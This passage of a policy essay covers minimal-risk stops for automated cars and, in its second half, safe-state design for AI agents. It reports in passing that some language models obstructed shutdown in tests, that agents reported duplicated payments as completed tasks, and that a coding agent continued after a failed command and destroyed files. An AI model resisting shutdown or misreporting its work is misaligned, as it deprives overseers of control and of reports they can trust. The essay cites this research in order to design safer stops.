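SAE's objection has some force, because if each manufacturer decided for itself which places were unsafe, a company with strict criteria would report more failures than a careless one. But the rules could avoid this by requiring manufacturers to report where every such stop ended and how long the vehicle stood there, and letting the authorities judge whether the place was safe, much as California does for immobilised cars.

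In July the drafters removed the guidance's provisions about the chosen stopping place and added the situation in which the system does not reach a safe state in the way the manufacturer's safety case describes. The manufacturer therefore partly sets the standard for this kind of failure. A stop in the lane could count as a failure if the manufacturer promised a stop on the shoulder, but it is a success if the manufacturer promised only a stop in the lane. This gives manufacturers a reason to promise little in their safety cases, although assessors can reject one in which they promise too little.

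The group agreed to revisit cases where a vehicle's stopping place may have contributed to a collision before the vehicle moved on. The successor group has until January 2029 to deliver its draft amendments. The guidance should reach the World Forum in November 2026, and a vote is possible in March 2027 (GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026)).

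A separate rule forbids unreasonable disruption of traffic, and Britain proposed softer wording for the guidance on it in April 2026. An automated vehicle joining a motorway, slowing for a traffic light or waiting to turn across oncoming traffic may make others adjust their speed without breaking the rule. This is sensible, because a car often cannot leave a side street without making someone slow down. But these examples all involve ordinary driving and give little help with a vehicle that has made a safe stop and blocks a lane for 40 minutes. Manufacturers are largely left to work out in their safety cases how the duty to stop relates to the duty not to disrupt traffic.

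### Comments to the American regulator

In January 2026, NHTSA asked for comments on the draft global regulation, including whether its requirements were feasible and compatible with American safety standards. Consumer Reports (2026), a non-profit organisation that tests products, supported much of the draft but wanted stronger checks on manufacturers. It warned that because American manufacturers certify their own vehicles, a safety case could become a "documentation exercise" if nobody outside the company reviews it. It asked for independent assessment and objective criteria to measure whether a system matches the draft's benchmark of a competent and careful human driver.

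Consumer Reports also wanted crash reports to state whether the system had issued a request to intervene or started a minimal risk condition, and whether remote staff were involved. It asked for the number of miles driven with the system active, because crash counts mean little without it.

Handovers would be better compared per request than per mile. A system that drives 10,000 miles between requests and one that makes a request every ten miles could have the same crash rate per mile, even if drivers of the first usually failed to respond. Regulators would need to know how many requests went unanswered, including those that ended in an uneventful stop.

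The car industry was mostly favourable. In comments of 23 February, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), a trade association, commended NHTSA's efforts. OICA, the international manufacturers' association, welcomed both texts at the UN and asked for more harmonisation of the rules on using automated vehicles. AAMVA (2026), which represents the state officials who license drivers and register vehicles, also liked the approach and preferred performance-based requirements to prescriptive ones.

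NHTSA has since begun to revise its voluntary guidance on automated driving. In July 2026 it opened a year-long consultation on possible chapters, including remote assistance, behaviour after a crash and interactions with emergency responders.

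## Does a mandatory stop admit that human takeover cannot be relied on?

A rule that requires a car to stop when its driver does not take over assumes that some drivers will not take over. Whether it also admits that drivers cannot be relied on depends on what that phrase means. The rules openly accept that drivers will sometimes fail, as engineers expect of any person or part. They also go some way towards accepting the stronger claim that drivers fail too often to keep the car safe, although they still give the driver the duty to take over and often the blame for not doing so.

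### The case that it does

The stop begins only after a driver has not responded to a warning, so it would be unnecessary if drivers always responded. Germany's 2017 Act has no rule for a driver who does not take over, while the UN lane-keeping regulation covers this case in detail.

The UN regulation also requires every approved car to be able to make the stop, whatever the evidence about its drivers. It has no exemption for manufacturers who prove that, say, 99.9% of drivers respond in time. That makes sense if the drafters doubted that any realistic test could show that failures to respond are rare enough to ignore.

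A mandatory stop also blurs the line between Level 3 and Level 4. The German federal government's 2021 evaluation describes a simplified naming scheme that a German expert round table approved in 2019, with three categories: assistance, automation and autonomy. Autonomy begins at Level 4, where the automation can drop out without harming anyone, for example by performing a risk-minimal manoeuvre. But a Level 3 car under the lane-keeping regulation must also be able to bring itself to a stop, and the faster ones must be able to change lanes while doing so. By this test, the two levels differ mainly in how well the car stops, so each improvement to the Level 3 stop narrows the difference.

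A good stop also changes what the driver contributes. If the car can reach the hard shoulder by itself, a driver who takes over mainly lets it carry on to the next exit instead of waiting to be moved. The Technical Supervision has a similar job in German law. Schwartz (2025) explains in *Außervertragliche Haftung für selbstfahrende Fahrzeuge*, a dissertation on liability, that it exists so that a vehicle that has stopped at its limits can continue. The comparison is weaker for a car that can only halt in a live lane, because that car still needs its driver for safety.

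### The case that it does not

Many trains have a dead man's handle, a lever or pedal that the driver must keep pressed. If the driver releases it, the brakes come on. Railways adopted it because a single faint could kill a trainload of people, not because drivers faint often. On this view, we can infer from a backup how bad a failure would be, but very little about how often it happens.

Takeover also remains the preferred outcome under the rules. Their many provisions about blinking, seat belts and vibrating seats suggest that the drafters had not given up on drivers taking over.

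The driver's duty to take over also remains. The Bundesregierung says the system must "additionally" keep the manoeuvre in reserve in case the driver does not take over, and describes that failure as the driver's responsibility. These positions are consistent. Traffic engineers often keep all the lights at a junction red for a moment between phases to protect people from drivers who run the light, but those drivers still break the law.

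The railway comparison is limited because automation itself makes the human backup less available. A train driver is already driving, so letting go of the handle interrupts that task, whereas a Level 3 driver may lawfully read a book. In simulator studies, long automated drives also made many participants drowsy.

The car's brakes and sensors may also be in worse shape than the train's. When a train driver collapses, nothing is wrong with the train. A car often issues its takeover demand because of a failed sensor or heavy snow, which can also impair the stop that the same system must then carry out. This matters little for a planned event such as a motorway exit, since the car is still well within its limits.

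Even the railway device can fail to detect an incapacitated driver. In January 2003 a driver had a heart attack at the controls near Waterfall, south of Sydney, and his train overturned on a bend, killing him and six passengers. The official inquiry found that the weight of an incapacitated driver's legs could hold the pedal in place. A guard on board could have applied the emergency brake but did not. A mandatory stop therefore removes the need for the driver to respond, but the machine must still detect the lack of a response.

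### Three orders of events

How much a rule expects of people depends on when the system asks for help, or whether it asks at all.

| Order | Example | What it assumes about the person | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask, then stop | UN lane-keeping regulation | Someone fit to drive is in the seat and will usually respond within seconds | The car stops |
| Stop, then ask | German driverless vehicle at a blocked street | Someone competent will answer eventually | The vehicle stays where it is |
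| Halt on command | Article 14 of the EU AI Act | Someone is watching, notices the problem and acts | The system carries on |

A system that asks a human to take over before it stops needs a quick response. The stop protects people if no response comes, but not if the response is poor, such as when a driver takes the wheel in confusion.

If a system stops before asking for help, the person who answers needs knowledge more than speed, so German law requires the Technical Supervision to be qualified rather than to monitor constantly. Because the vehicle is already stationary when it asks, this approach works only where it can safely stand still for as long as an answer might take. That wait can be long, as it was during San Francisco's power cut.

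A rule that the system must halt on command depends the most on human attention, because the person may get no warning and has to spot an error that the system itself has not detected. The rule seems to give people the most control, since the system stops only when a person decides it should, and it implies the least about human weakness.

Lawmakers can require both a stop button and an automatic stop, and having one is no reason to leave out the other. The driver of a Level 2 car, for example, can switch the assistance off, and the car must still stop by itself if the driver does not respond.

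### How the safety claim moves from the driver to the stop

As an invented example, suppose a fleet of Level 3 cars issues 100,000 transition demands in a year and drivers leave 1% of them unanswered. The cars must then make 1,000 stops. If one stop in 500 ends in a collision, there are 2 collisions. If drivers leave 10% unanswered, there are 10,000 stops and 20 collisions.

For *N* demands, a share *u* unanswered and a risk *c* of a collision per stop, the expected number of collisions is

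*N × u × c*.

The next table adds a worse stop and a case with no stop. In the last column, the car releases the controls, which a literal reading of the 2017 Act would have allowed, and half of these cars crash.

| Unanswered | Collisions if 1 stop in 50 goes wrong | Collisions if 1 stop in 500 goes wrong | Collisions without a stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20 | 2 | 500 |
| 10% | 200 | 20 | 5,000 |

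When 1% of takeover requests go unanswered, the better stop cuts collisions from 500 to 2, even though no more drivers respond. A fleet with the better stop does as well as one with the worse stop even if ten times as many of its drivers fail to respond. A manufacturer that wants to show its cars are safe can therefore improve the stop without trying to get more drivers to respond.

The risk of each stop depends on the width of the shoulder, the lighting and whether the drivers behind are paying attention. The rule still relies on human drivers, including some in other cars who receive no transition demand and have not agreed to act as a backup.

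Tests can also make the stop look safer than it is, because drivers may fail to respond when stopping is most dangerous. Suppose 10% of all takeover demands come at night, but 30% of the unanswered ones do, because tired drivers fall asleep. Suppose also that one in 100 night-time stops ends in a collision, compared with one in 1,000 daytime stops. If a test programme divided its stops between day and night in the same proportions as all demands, it would find 1.9 collisions per 1,000 stops, while the rate on the road would be 3.7.

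The calculation so far also leaves out the 99,000 demands that drivers did answer. If one in 10,000 of these leads to a collision because the driver takes over badly, that adds about 10 collisions, five times as many as the stops caused, so a debate that concentrates on drivers who don't respond can miss the larger risk.

This might suggest that the car should skip the question and always stop. Let *t* be the risk of a collision when a driver does take over. Asking first then carries an average risk per demand of

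*u × c + (1 − u) × t*,

while always stopping carries a risk of *c*. Asking first is safer whenever *t* is smaller than *c*, and the share of drivers who respond makes no difference to which option wins, as long as some of them do. With the figures above, asking first leads to about 12 collisions and always stopping leads to 200. The formula assumes that the car drives as safely as usual while it waits.

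Whether a vehicle should ask a human to take over before it stops depends on whether the handover or the stop is riskier. This seems the best reply to the view that a mandatory stop gives up on human takeover. On a fast motorway, where a stationary car is dangerous, it makes sense to ask even rather unreliable drivers, provided those who respond drive well enough. For a slow shuttle, stopping may be safer. The EU rule that driverless vehicles may change modes only at a standstill is consistent with a judgement that a handover on the move is riskier than stopping.

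Nobody has good figures for *u*, *c* or *t* in ordinary traffic. The Bundesregierung proposed a scientific evaluation, to be done when more capable lane-keeping systems were on the market. It noted that accident statistics would have to identify the equipped cars, that researchers would need access to vehicle data, and that the first numbers would be small. Manufacturers have since sold few such cars. The share of drivers who don't respond to a takeover request could also change once drivers learn that the car will stop by itself. This is one reason the Department for Transport wanted to keep the threat of prosecution.

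### Who pays and who is blamed in Germany

Suppose the driver of a Level 3 car falls asleep, the car stops in a motorway lane and a motorcyclist rides into it. To claim compensation, the motorcyclist does not need to find out whether the driver ignored a takeover request. According to the research service of the Deutscher Bundestag, the car's keeper (normally the owner) is liable for harm from its operation even if the keeper did nothing wrong. Only force majeure excuses the keeper, and a fault in the automation does not usually qualify. The injured person can claim directly from the keeper's insurer. For automated driving, the law has doubled the limit on this liability, to €10 million for personal injury.

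The driver is liable only if at fault, but the law presumes fault unless the driver proves they took proper care. The car must store the times at which the system was in use and any takeover requests, partly to establish whether the driver responded late or the system malfunctioned. A driver who did not respond to a recorded request will find it difficult to prove proper care. A driver who had a stroke has a much better case, because German civil law generally does not hold people responsible for harm they cause while unconscious. Sleep is harder to judge, and a court would probably want to know whether the driver noticed they were getting tired.

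In Schwartz's view, once a car has properly displayed the demand to take over, with enough time to respond, it is by definition no longer self-driving, and responsibility for driving passes to the driver. If the car issued the demand wrongly, the manufacturer may be liable for a defective product.

This division fits the 2017 Act, in which nothing happens after the demand. It fits the lane-keeping regulation less well, because there the system keeps driving and carries out the stop while the driver does nothing. If the car stops in the lane when it could have reached the shoulder, the system determined where it stopped, even if the driver's failure to respond led to the stop. The quality of the stop should therefore be a separate product liability question.

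The research service reports, however, that insurers who have paid a victim often fail to recover the money from the manufacturer, because software faults are hard to prove and access to the data is limited. A new EU product liability directive, which member states must put into national law by 9 December 2026, expressly treats software as a product and should ease the burden of proof in technically complex cases. Until then, it is much harder to prove that the car stopped badly than that the driver failed to respond, which the car has recorded.

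The presumption of fault that applies to the driver does not apply to the Technical Supervision, so an injured person has to show that it negligently breached its duties. A professional who fails to respond to a stationary shuttle therefore faces a milder rule than a private driver who fails to respond to a moving car. This makes some sense because the shuttle has already stopped, but it puts the heavier burden on the less trained person.

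### The British Act of 2024

Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, passed on 20 May 2024, regulates the criminal side more precisely. It calls the person in the driver's seat the "user-in-charge", defined as someone who is in the vehicle and in position to control it, but is not controlling it, while an authorised self-driving feature is engaged. The definition was not yet in force when the Act was passed.

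The user-in-charge commits no offence through the way the vehicle drives. Shoosmiths' *Automated Vehicles Act spotlight on liability*, a law firm's summary, explains that the authorised self-driving entity, the company answerable for the feature, is primarily responsible instead. Part 2 of the Act, *Criminal liability for vehicle use* (2024), counts signals and lighting as part of the way a vehicle is driven, but not the driver's condition or qualifications, so the immunity does not excuse being drunk or having no licence.

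The immunity also ends if the user does not answer a transition demand that meets the authorisation requirements. Once the transition period is over, the user can be liable for driving offences and for accidents that the vehicle causes, according to Shoosmiths. The immunity does not end in this way if the demand fell short of the requirements, for instance because the warning was too quiet. This resembles Schwartz's division of liability in Germany, where a faulty demand points to the manufacturer and an unanswered one to the driver.

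The Act is more generous to people who do respond. A user might take the wheel three seconds before a crash that the car's approach speed has made unavoidable. They would keep the immunity for what the car did earlier, unless their own driving afterwards fell below the standard of a careful and competent driver "in the circumstances", which presumably include having had only three seconds.

A user who does not take over loses the immunity, but a prosecutor still has to prove an offence. In English law, a sudden and unforeseeable loss of consciousness is generally a defence. Courts have been less lenient with drivers who fall asleep, reasoning that they should have stopped when they felt tired. That reasoning is less convincing when the car was driving itself and the user had been told they need not watch the road.

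The timing is also awkward because the user's immunity ends with the transition period, at about the time the car starts to stop on its own. The law therefore returns responsibility to the user just when the car has detected that they are not taking over.

### Moral crumple zones and human oversight

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist of technology, argues that people who had little control over an automated system often take the blame when it fails. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, a human operator can absorb the blame and protect the technology. Her cases include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the crash of Air France Flight 447, in which the autopilot disconnected and the crew mishandled the aircraft.

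A Level 3 driver fits the description fairly well. They get a few seconds to understand a situation the system could not handle, and a record shows whether they managed it. But a driver also chooses to switch the system on, enjoys the free time, and has a simple duty that most people can meet when awake. Blaming someone who read the demand and went back to their film seems fair, so the criticism applies better to a driver who fell asleep because the drive was dull.

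Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 policies that rely on people to check the output of public-sector software. He concludes that people are mostly unable to do what these policies expect. He also concludes that the policies create a false sense of security, which helps agencies justify using flawed tools. He wants agencies to produce evidence that the oversight works before they rely on it.

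A mandatory stop answers part of this criticism, because the car has to cope if the oversight fails. But it could also create its own false sense of security. An authority may worry less about a confusing handover if it knows the car will stop anyway, although the stop does not help drivers who respond badly. Green's demand for evidence applies to both the stop and the driver, and so far there is little evidence for either.

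In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), the legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price point out that laws place people in automated systems for different reasons, such as to correct errors, to take over or shut the system down in an emergency, or to make somebody accountable. They criticise lawmakers who add a human without deciding which job the person has, since each job needs its own conditions.

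Before the stop became compulsory, the Level 3 driver had to take over in an emergency and was accountable for the outcome. As cars get better at stopping themselves, safety depends less on the driver taking over, but the driver remains just as accountable. If this continues, the driver could end up in the seat mainly to be held responsible. The driver would still be needed to move a stopped car off the road, but that hardly justifies presuming them at fault for a collision.

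Johann Laux takes a more favourable view of rules that allow for human failure. His article *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (2023) starts from the finding that overseers are unreliable and proposes designing institutions around it, as democracies do when they limit terms of office and let courts review decisions. Regular elections do not imply that politicians are useless, and a mandatory stop can likewise be read as a sensible precaution about people whom the system still needs.

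That reading would be easier to accept if the rules on blame made the same allowance. The car's monitoring may have detected that the driver fell asleep or slumped forward a minute before the takeover request. But the data that the Bundestag's research service lists for German cars are the position, times of use and takeover requests, not the driver's condition. A court may therefore learn that the driver did not respond, but not whether the driver was able to.

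## What a safe state means for software agents

Article 14(4)(e) of the AI Act requires a halt in a "safe state" without defining one, which is hard to apply to software agents. These are programs, usually built on a language model, that take a series of actions in other systems on someone's behalf. The difficulty arises because stopping an agent, unlike stopping a car in its lane, leaves in place everything it has already done in those systems, such as the rejections a recruitment tool has sent.

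Financial regulators have dealt with part of the problem for trading algorithms, which place orders on exchanges without a person approving each one.

### How trading algorithms stop

On 1 August 2012, a program that the American broker Knight Capital used to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to exchanges began sending erroneous orders. Knight had just installed new code for the program, but a technician had missed one of the eight servers. That server still contained code that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new type of order activated it. The old code should have stopped once it had filled a customer's order, but in 2005 Knight had moved the function that counted the filled shares and had not retested the code.

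According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's settlement order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades in 45 minutes, or nearly 1,500 a second.

Knight relied on people to notice such errors. Its monitoring tool raised no automatic alerts and did not show the limits that staff were supposed to watch. Senior staff saw unwanted shares pile up in an account with a $2 million limit, but that limit could not block orders. While they looked for the cause, the technology team removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which activated the old code there too.

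When the orders stopped, Knight owned about $3.5 billion of some shares and had sold short about $3.15 billion of others, which it would have to buy back. It lost over $460 million on these positions, about 7% of their combined value. Stopping the orders ended the error, but Knight was still exposed to later changes in the prices of those shares.

If the positions grew at a steady rate, a halt after one minute would have left Knight with about $150 million of them instead of $6.65 billion. The law effectively required such a halt already, because the market access rule of 2010 requires brokers to have controls designed to prevent orders that exceed a preset capital limit or appear to be duplicates. The SEC (2013) announced that Knight would pay $12 million to settle the charges, in the first enforcement action under this rule. A capital limit works without anyone watching, and it sets in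 advance how large the position can be when the algorithm stops.

EU law also provides for an emergency stop, but a person has to use it. *Resilience of Trading Systems*, a chapter of Delegated Regulation 2017/589, requires investment firms to have a "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders. Firms must also be able to identify which algorithm and which trader is responsible for each order. ESMA (2017), the EU's securities regulator, considers the kill function essential, particularly when an algorithm does not behave as expected.

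Some exchanges also act when a trading firm stops sending messages. Under Cboe's *Automatic Cancel on Disconnect or Malfunction*, the exchange cancels all of a member's open orders if it has received no message for two "heartbeat" intervals. A heartbeat is a short message that a computer sends regularly to show that it is still connected. At the recommended interval of five seconds, the exchange cancels the orders after ten seconds, the same as the minimum wait in the UN lane-keeping regulation. Cboe says a broken connection could otherwise leave orders "stuck in an unknown state".

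CME Group's *Cancel on Disconnect* describes a similar service for futures and options, which is on by default for new connections. The service leaves in place any order that a trader has marked to stay open until cancelled or until a set date, presumably because the trader wants it to outlast a disconnection.

Both services detect when a computer stops communicating, so if a trader faints while the program keeps sending messages to the exchange, the orders stay open. Cancelling orders can also increase the risk. For example, a firm may have a standing order to sell its shares if the price falls too far, and without that order nothing limits the loss.

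None of these stops reverses a completed trade. The FCA's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584*, a copy of EU rules for exchanges in the British regulator's handbook, mentions cancelling trades only when the exchange's own systems malfunction. The law therefore requires a faulty trading algorithm to be halted but leaves the firm to deal with any remaining positions, and it may have to make further trades to close them.

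### Six conditions for a safe state

A definition for agents must also cover those remains. *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (2026) defines safe states as those in which the system is stable and operational and the agent can faithfully carry out its task. This definition suits an agent that repairs some damage and then resumes its task, but an agent whose supervisor has stopped responding needs a state in which it can remain without continuing the task.

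An agent can be considered to be in such a state if:

1. it starts nothing new that affects other systems, and nothing it started earlier is still running;
2. every half-finished piece of work is either complete or compensated;
3. a list shows each action whose outcome is unknown;
4. it holds no locks that keep others from working, and no credentials that it could still use;
5. its helper processes and scheduled tasks have ended;
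6. a person who can act on all this has been told.

The first condition is harder to meet than it looks, because stopping the language model does not necessarily stop the action it requested. Joshi (2026), in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, tested this on a harness he had built, the program that carries out a language model's actions. In one mode, he interrupted a 30-second command. The harness immediately reported "aborted before completion", but the command ran to the end and had its full effect in all three attempts. *Stop Means Stop* (2026) also found that stop functions in agent frameworks do not always do what they imply. Its remedy is a gate outside the agent that holds back each action until it is clear that the action is still allowed.

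Such a gate can't recall a request that another company's service has already accepted. An agent that has just submitted an invoice payment to a bank may be unable to stop the payment, so the agent has to list it.

The order of the steps matters for the fourth condition. If an operator revokes the agent's bank access first, the agent can no longer check whether its last payment arrived. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a reference design, therefore requires any revocation of access to define what happens to operations already under way, and requires a terminated agent to leave a record of its final state. Locks need the same care, because a program that dies while holding one can block everyone else who needs the same file.

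An agent that can start other agents is even harder to stop, and stopping it can trigger new activity. *Safe AI Evaluation* (2026) proposes a separate shutdown controller that uses records of related work to cancel tasks, disable schedules and revoke access. An independent program then checks that the work has stopped. According to the paper, the controller may interrupt unrelated work if the records are incomplete, and it can stop only what is still under the operator's control. The agents must not be able to change the records or the controller. In tests, some language models have obstructed attempts to shut them down, so a stop should not depend on the agent's cooperation.

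The last condition leaves open whom the agent should tell, since the usual person isn't answering. *Software Engineering in the Agent Era* (2026) uses the term "takeoverability" for how well a newly authorised person can find out the current state, get the necessary permissions and stop high-risk agents. The agent's final report should therefore make sense to somebody who has never seen the task.

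An agent can't always meet all six conditions. If a payment service offers no way to look up a payment, the agent can only list the payment's status as unknown. It then reaches the attainable condition but not the expected one, like a car that can only brake in its own lane.

### Undoing half-finished work

A transaction is the strictest protection against half-finished work. It groups changes so that either all of them take effect or none does. If a program moves €100 between two accounts in one database and fails halfway, the database discards the first change. But an agent usually works with services that belong to different companies, and no single database can discard changes in all of them.

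A checkpoint is a saved state to which a program can return after a fault. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores both the agent's context (the text its model works from) and its working environment, and keeps a memory of earlier attempts for the agent to learn from. This suits work such as editing code in a folder, but restoring a checkpoint can't unsend an email. According to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), several works from 2026 show that restoring a checkpoint can repeat actions in the outside world unless the system has recorded which ones already took effect. For example, an agent restored to a point before it made a payment may pay again.

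The alternative is a compensating action, a new action that offsets one that cannot be undone, such as a refund for a payment already sent. In 1987 the computer scientists Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem described a way of organising such actions, which they called a saga. Each step *T* in a sequence has a compensating action *C*. If the sequence fails after step *k*, the program runs the compensating actions in reverse:

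*T₁, T₂, …, Tₖ, Cₖ, …, C₂, C₁*.

Compensating actions run in reverse order because later steps may depend on earlier ones. *POLAR* (2026) describes two systems that apply this idea to language-model agents. SagaLLM (2025) prepares the compensating actions when it plans the work and runs them in reverse order if something fails. STRATUS keeps a stack of the actions it has taken, and a separate agent uses the stack to undo them if a measure of severity indicates that it should.

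Some steps can be compensated more fully than others. *Atomix* (2026) gives the example of a trip where a flight hold is refundable, a hotel booking can be cancelled for a fee, and a confirmation email is irreversible. Atomix, a system that manages agents' actions, can hold back some effects until it is safe to release them. For the trip, the simplest way to do this is to send the email last.

*Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that compensation is a separate operation that needs its own permission and can fail or end with an unknown outcome. Deleting the record of a message does not retract the message.

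*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) logs an agent's actions and, when an error occurs, looks for a compensating action for each one. If it cannot find one, it assumes that the action had no side effects. That is reasonable for a web search but wrong for an email, which has no compensating action because nobody can take it back. For a safe state, it would be better to assume that an action with no known compensating action is irreversible until somebody has shown otherwise.

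*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of memory and state in agents, found that only 27 of 435 works offered any way to roll back changes. Fewer still offered a way to undo effects outside the agent, such as a payment or a deletion. The survey selected works on agents' memory, so it may have missed some that specialise in recovery.

Some damage can't be compensated at all. In July 2025 Anuraag Gupta, a product manager, published an account of losing files to Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent. He had asked it to move a folder's contents to a new folder. The command to create the new folder failed, but the agent carried on as if it had worked. In Windows, moving a file to a folder that doesn't exist can give the file the folder's name instead. Each file therefore overwrote the one before it, and only the last survived.

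No later action could bring the files back, but the agent could have prevented the loss by checking that the folder existed. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) likewise treats compensation as weaker than prevention for irreversible payments, messages and physical actions.

### Actions with an unknown outcome

Agents can't always determine whether their actions took effect. If a payment request times out, it may never have reached the bank, the confirmation may have been lost after the bank paid, or the bank may still be processing the request and pay a minute later. The agent gets the same error in all three cases.

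An agent that tries an action again without checking whether it succeeded can carry it out twice. In *UndoBench*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) gave agents business tasks and suppressed the confirmation of an action that had succeeded. Agents that blindly tried again duplicated the action in 53% of trials. In a wire-transfer task the figure was 35%, but it fell to zero when each payment had an idempotency key, a unique reference that lets the service recognise a repeated request and avoid carrying it out twice. The main experiment used two small language models, so it probably overstates how often the strongest agents duplicate actions.

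*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested nine recent models on simulated services in 25,930 runs. The strongest models almost always checked whether an action had gone through before repeating it. They duplicated the action in 0.5% of runs when only the confirmation was lost, but in 56% of runs when the original request was still under way and the check found nothing.

Li also proves that checking alone cannot solve this without a known limit on how long a request can take. An agent that always repeats an unconfirmed payment within ten minutes pays the supplier twice if the original request takes eleven. An agent that never repeats a payment leaves the supplier unpaid if the original request was lost. After ten minutes the agent cannot tell a slow payment from a lost one, so no rule based on what it can see will be right in both cases.

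Waiting longer helps if the delay is short and predictable. In the simulation, a two-minute wait gave the right result in 99% of runs when requests always took 90 seconds. When delays varied from 40 seconds to two hours, an hour's wait gave the right result in only 84%. When every service supported idempotency keys and software attached them automatically, 94% of runs gave the right result, and runs took about a minute and a half on average.

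Agents reported that the task was complete in 90% of the runs in which they had duplicated something. Their summaries are therefore unreliable, and the list of unknown actions should come from a log that the harness keeps. The strongest models duplicated fewer actions on services that offered no way to check whether an action had gone through (13%) than on services that did (28% to 31%). When they couldn't check, they usually asked a human operator, who answered after 15 simulated minutes. When they could, they checked too early and trusted the result. Asking an operator protects least when the supervisor is absent, because there may be nobody to answer.

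Zhu and colleagues list the options that remain for an agent in this position: look for more evidence, wait, repeat the action with a valid key, continue with unrelated work, compensate, or hand the task to an authorised person. In their experiment with two language models, a planning program that recommended the next step raised the number of tasks with a certified safe completion from 9 to 30 out of 58. The researchers accept that a task can legitimately remain unresolved if there is no trustworthy evidence of whether an action is still pending.

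### When nobody answers an approval request

Many agents have to ask a person before they run a command or spend money. If the person doesn't answer, the agent can follow one of four defaults.

| Default | What the agent does | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | Treats silence as a no | Useful work stays undone |
| Wait | Keeps the request open | The task may stall for days without anyone noticing |
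| Proceed | Acts without approval | An absent person's right to approve protects nobody |
| Reversible work only | Goes on with what it can undo | It may misjudge what is reversible |

Waiting seems to be the most common default. Joshi compared five agent harnesses and found that four wait indefinitely when a request goes unanswered. This is weak evidence, because it comes from his notes and he did not record the versions he tested. *Graph-Based Agentic AI with LangGraph* (2026) reports that LangGraph, a widely used toolkit for building agents, also pauses at a review point until a reviewer responds.

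An open approval request can get lost when software restarts, however. *When Routine Operations Break Architectural Pattern Relationships in LLM Agent Harnesses* (2026) found that OpenCode, a coding agent, kept a request open while the user's program disconnected and reconnected. Deep Agents, a toolkit related to LangGraph, kept a request only if the restarted program had access to the same saved data. The study also found a way for a Deep Agents action to run after a person had rejected it.

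Some research systems treat silence as a refusal. In *Right to History* (2026), an operator can set a time limit for approvals, after which the system treats an unanswered request as if a person had rejected it. Joshi recommends refusing immediately when nobody is there to ask, such as during an overnight task. He also recommends explaining the source of the refusal, because a model that receives only "denied" may try again or look for a way around it.

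It is rarely sensible to proceed. Suppose the approver would have refused a share *p* of requests, a wrong action costs *L* and a delay costs *D*. Then proceeding is better than waiting only if

*p × L < (1 − p) × D*.

In an invented example, 1% of payment requests are fraudulent, a fraudulent payment loses €5,000 and a late payment costs €20. Proceeding without an answer then costs €50 per request on average, while waiting costs about €20. The gap may be wider, because people may hesitate longest over requests that look odd, so the unanswered ones could be fraudulent more often. Proceeding makes more sense when delay is harmful and the action carries little risk, such as restarting a failed backup.

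For such actions, *Software Engineering in the Agent Era* suggests approval in advance. Under this approach, agents can perform known, low-risk and reversible tasks, like collecting logs or preparing a rollback, but a person must approve irreversible ones. If that person is away, the system should continue safely, reduce what it does or wait in a controlled state. In *Agent-First Tool API* (2026), the system suspends only the action that needs approval, so the agent can work on other tasks while it waits.

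A reversible action can become irreversible. A scheduled payment is easy to cancel until the bank carries it out, so a payment that an agent schedules at 4 p.m. may be final by 5 p.m.

A late answer can be risky too. If an approver says yes after three days, the supplier's bank details may have changed. *Faramesh* (2026), a proposed control system for agents, evaluates an approved action again under current conditions before deciding whether to let it go ahead.

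Current products specify how an agent asks for permission in more detail than what it does when nobody answers. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares how they ask. The coding agents Claude Code, Copilot CLI and Cursor ask about individual commands by default. ChatGPT Actions offers a choice between allowing and denying, but a user who has left their desk has chosen neither.

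Guidance from laboratories and governments has a similar emphasis. In a 2023 paper on governing AI agents, OpenAI suggested that users should always be able to start a graceful shutdown of the whole agent or of one category of action. Singapore's framework for agentic AI, published in January 2026, advises organisations to require human approval at important checkpoints, such as before irreversible actions. Both measures help when a supervisor is present, but an agent still needs a rule for when the supervisor is absent.

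An agent can combine these defaults by refusing to do anything irreversible, keeping the request open, and beginning a safe stop once a time limit has passed. The time limit then triggers cleanup but neither approves nor denies the request. An agent waiting for approval has already paused, much like a German driverless vehicle that stops before asking for it. If nobody responds, the main loss is therefore time, as long as nothing else the agent started is still running.

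### An agent with 400 invoices and a silent approver

Suppose a company uses an agent to pay 400 invoices of €1,000 each, and an employee approves every payment. She approves the first 250, then stops responding at the 251st. The bank has confirmed 247 of the payments, but the requests for the other three timed out, so their outcome is unknown. One payment is awaiting approval, and the remaining 149 have not been started.

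The company might simply end the program. The agent would then start no new payments, though the three still in progress may go through. The risk of paying invoices twice depends on how the company records payments. If the accounting software marks invoices as paid only at the end of a batch, a colleague who restarts the job the next morning could pay all 250 again, at a cost of €250,000. If it marks each invoice when the bank confirms it, only the three unconfirmed ones look unpaid. If each of these independently has a 50% chance of having gone through, paying all three again has an 87.5% chance of producing at least one duplicate.

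Alternatively, the agent could reconcile its records with the bank's before it stops. It looks up the three payments by invoice number, which needs no new approval because it only reads data. If it finds only two, it shouldn't conclude that the third failed, because that payment may still be on its way. If the bank accepts idempotency keys and the key is still valid, the agent can safely resend the request, which the employee has already approved. Otherwise it lists the payment's status as unknown.

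The company should treat the uncertain €1,000 as spent until someone confirms whether the payment went through. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* applies this rule to spending limits, so that an agent can't exceed its budget by assuming that an unconfirmed payment failed.

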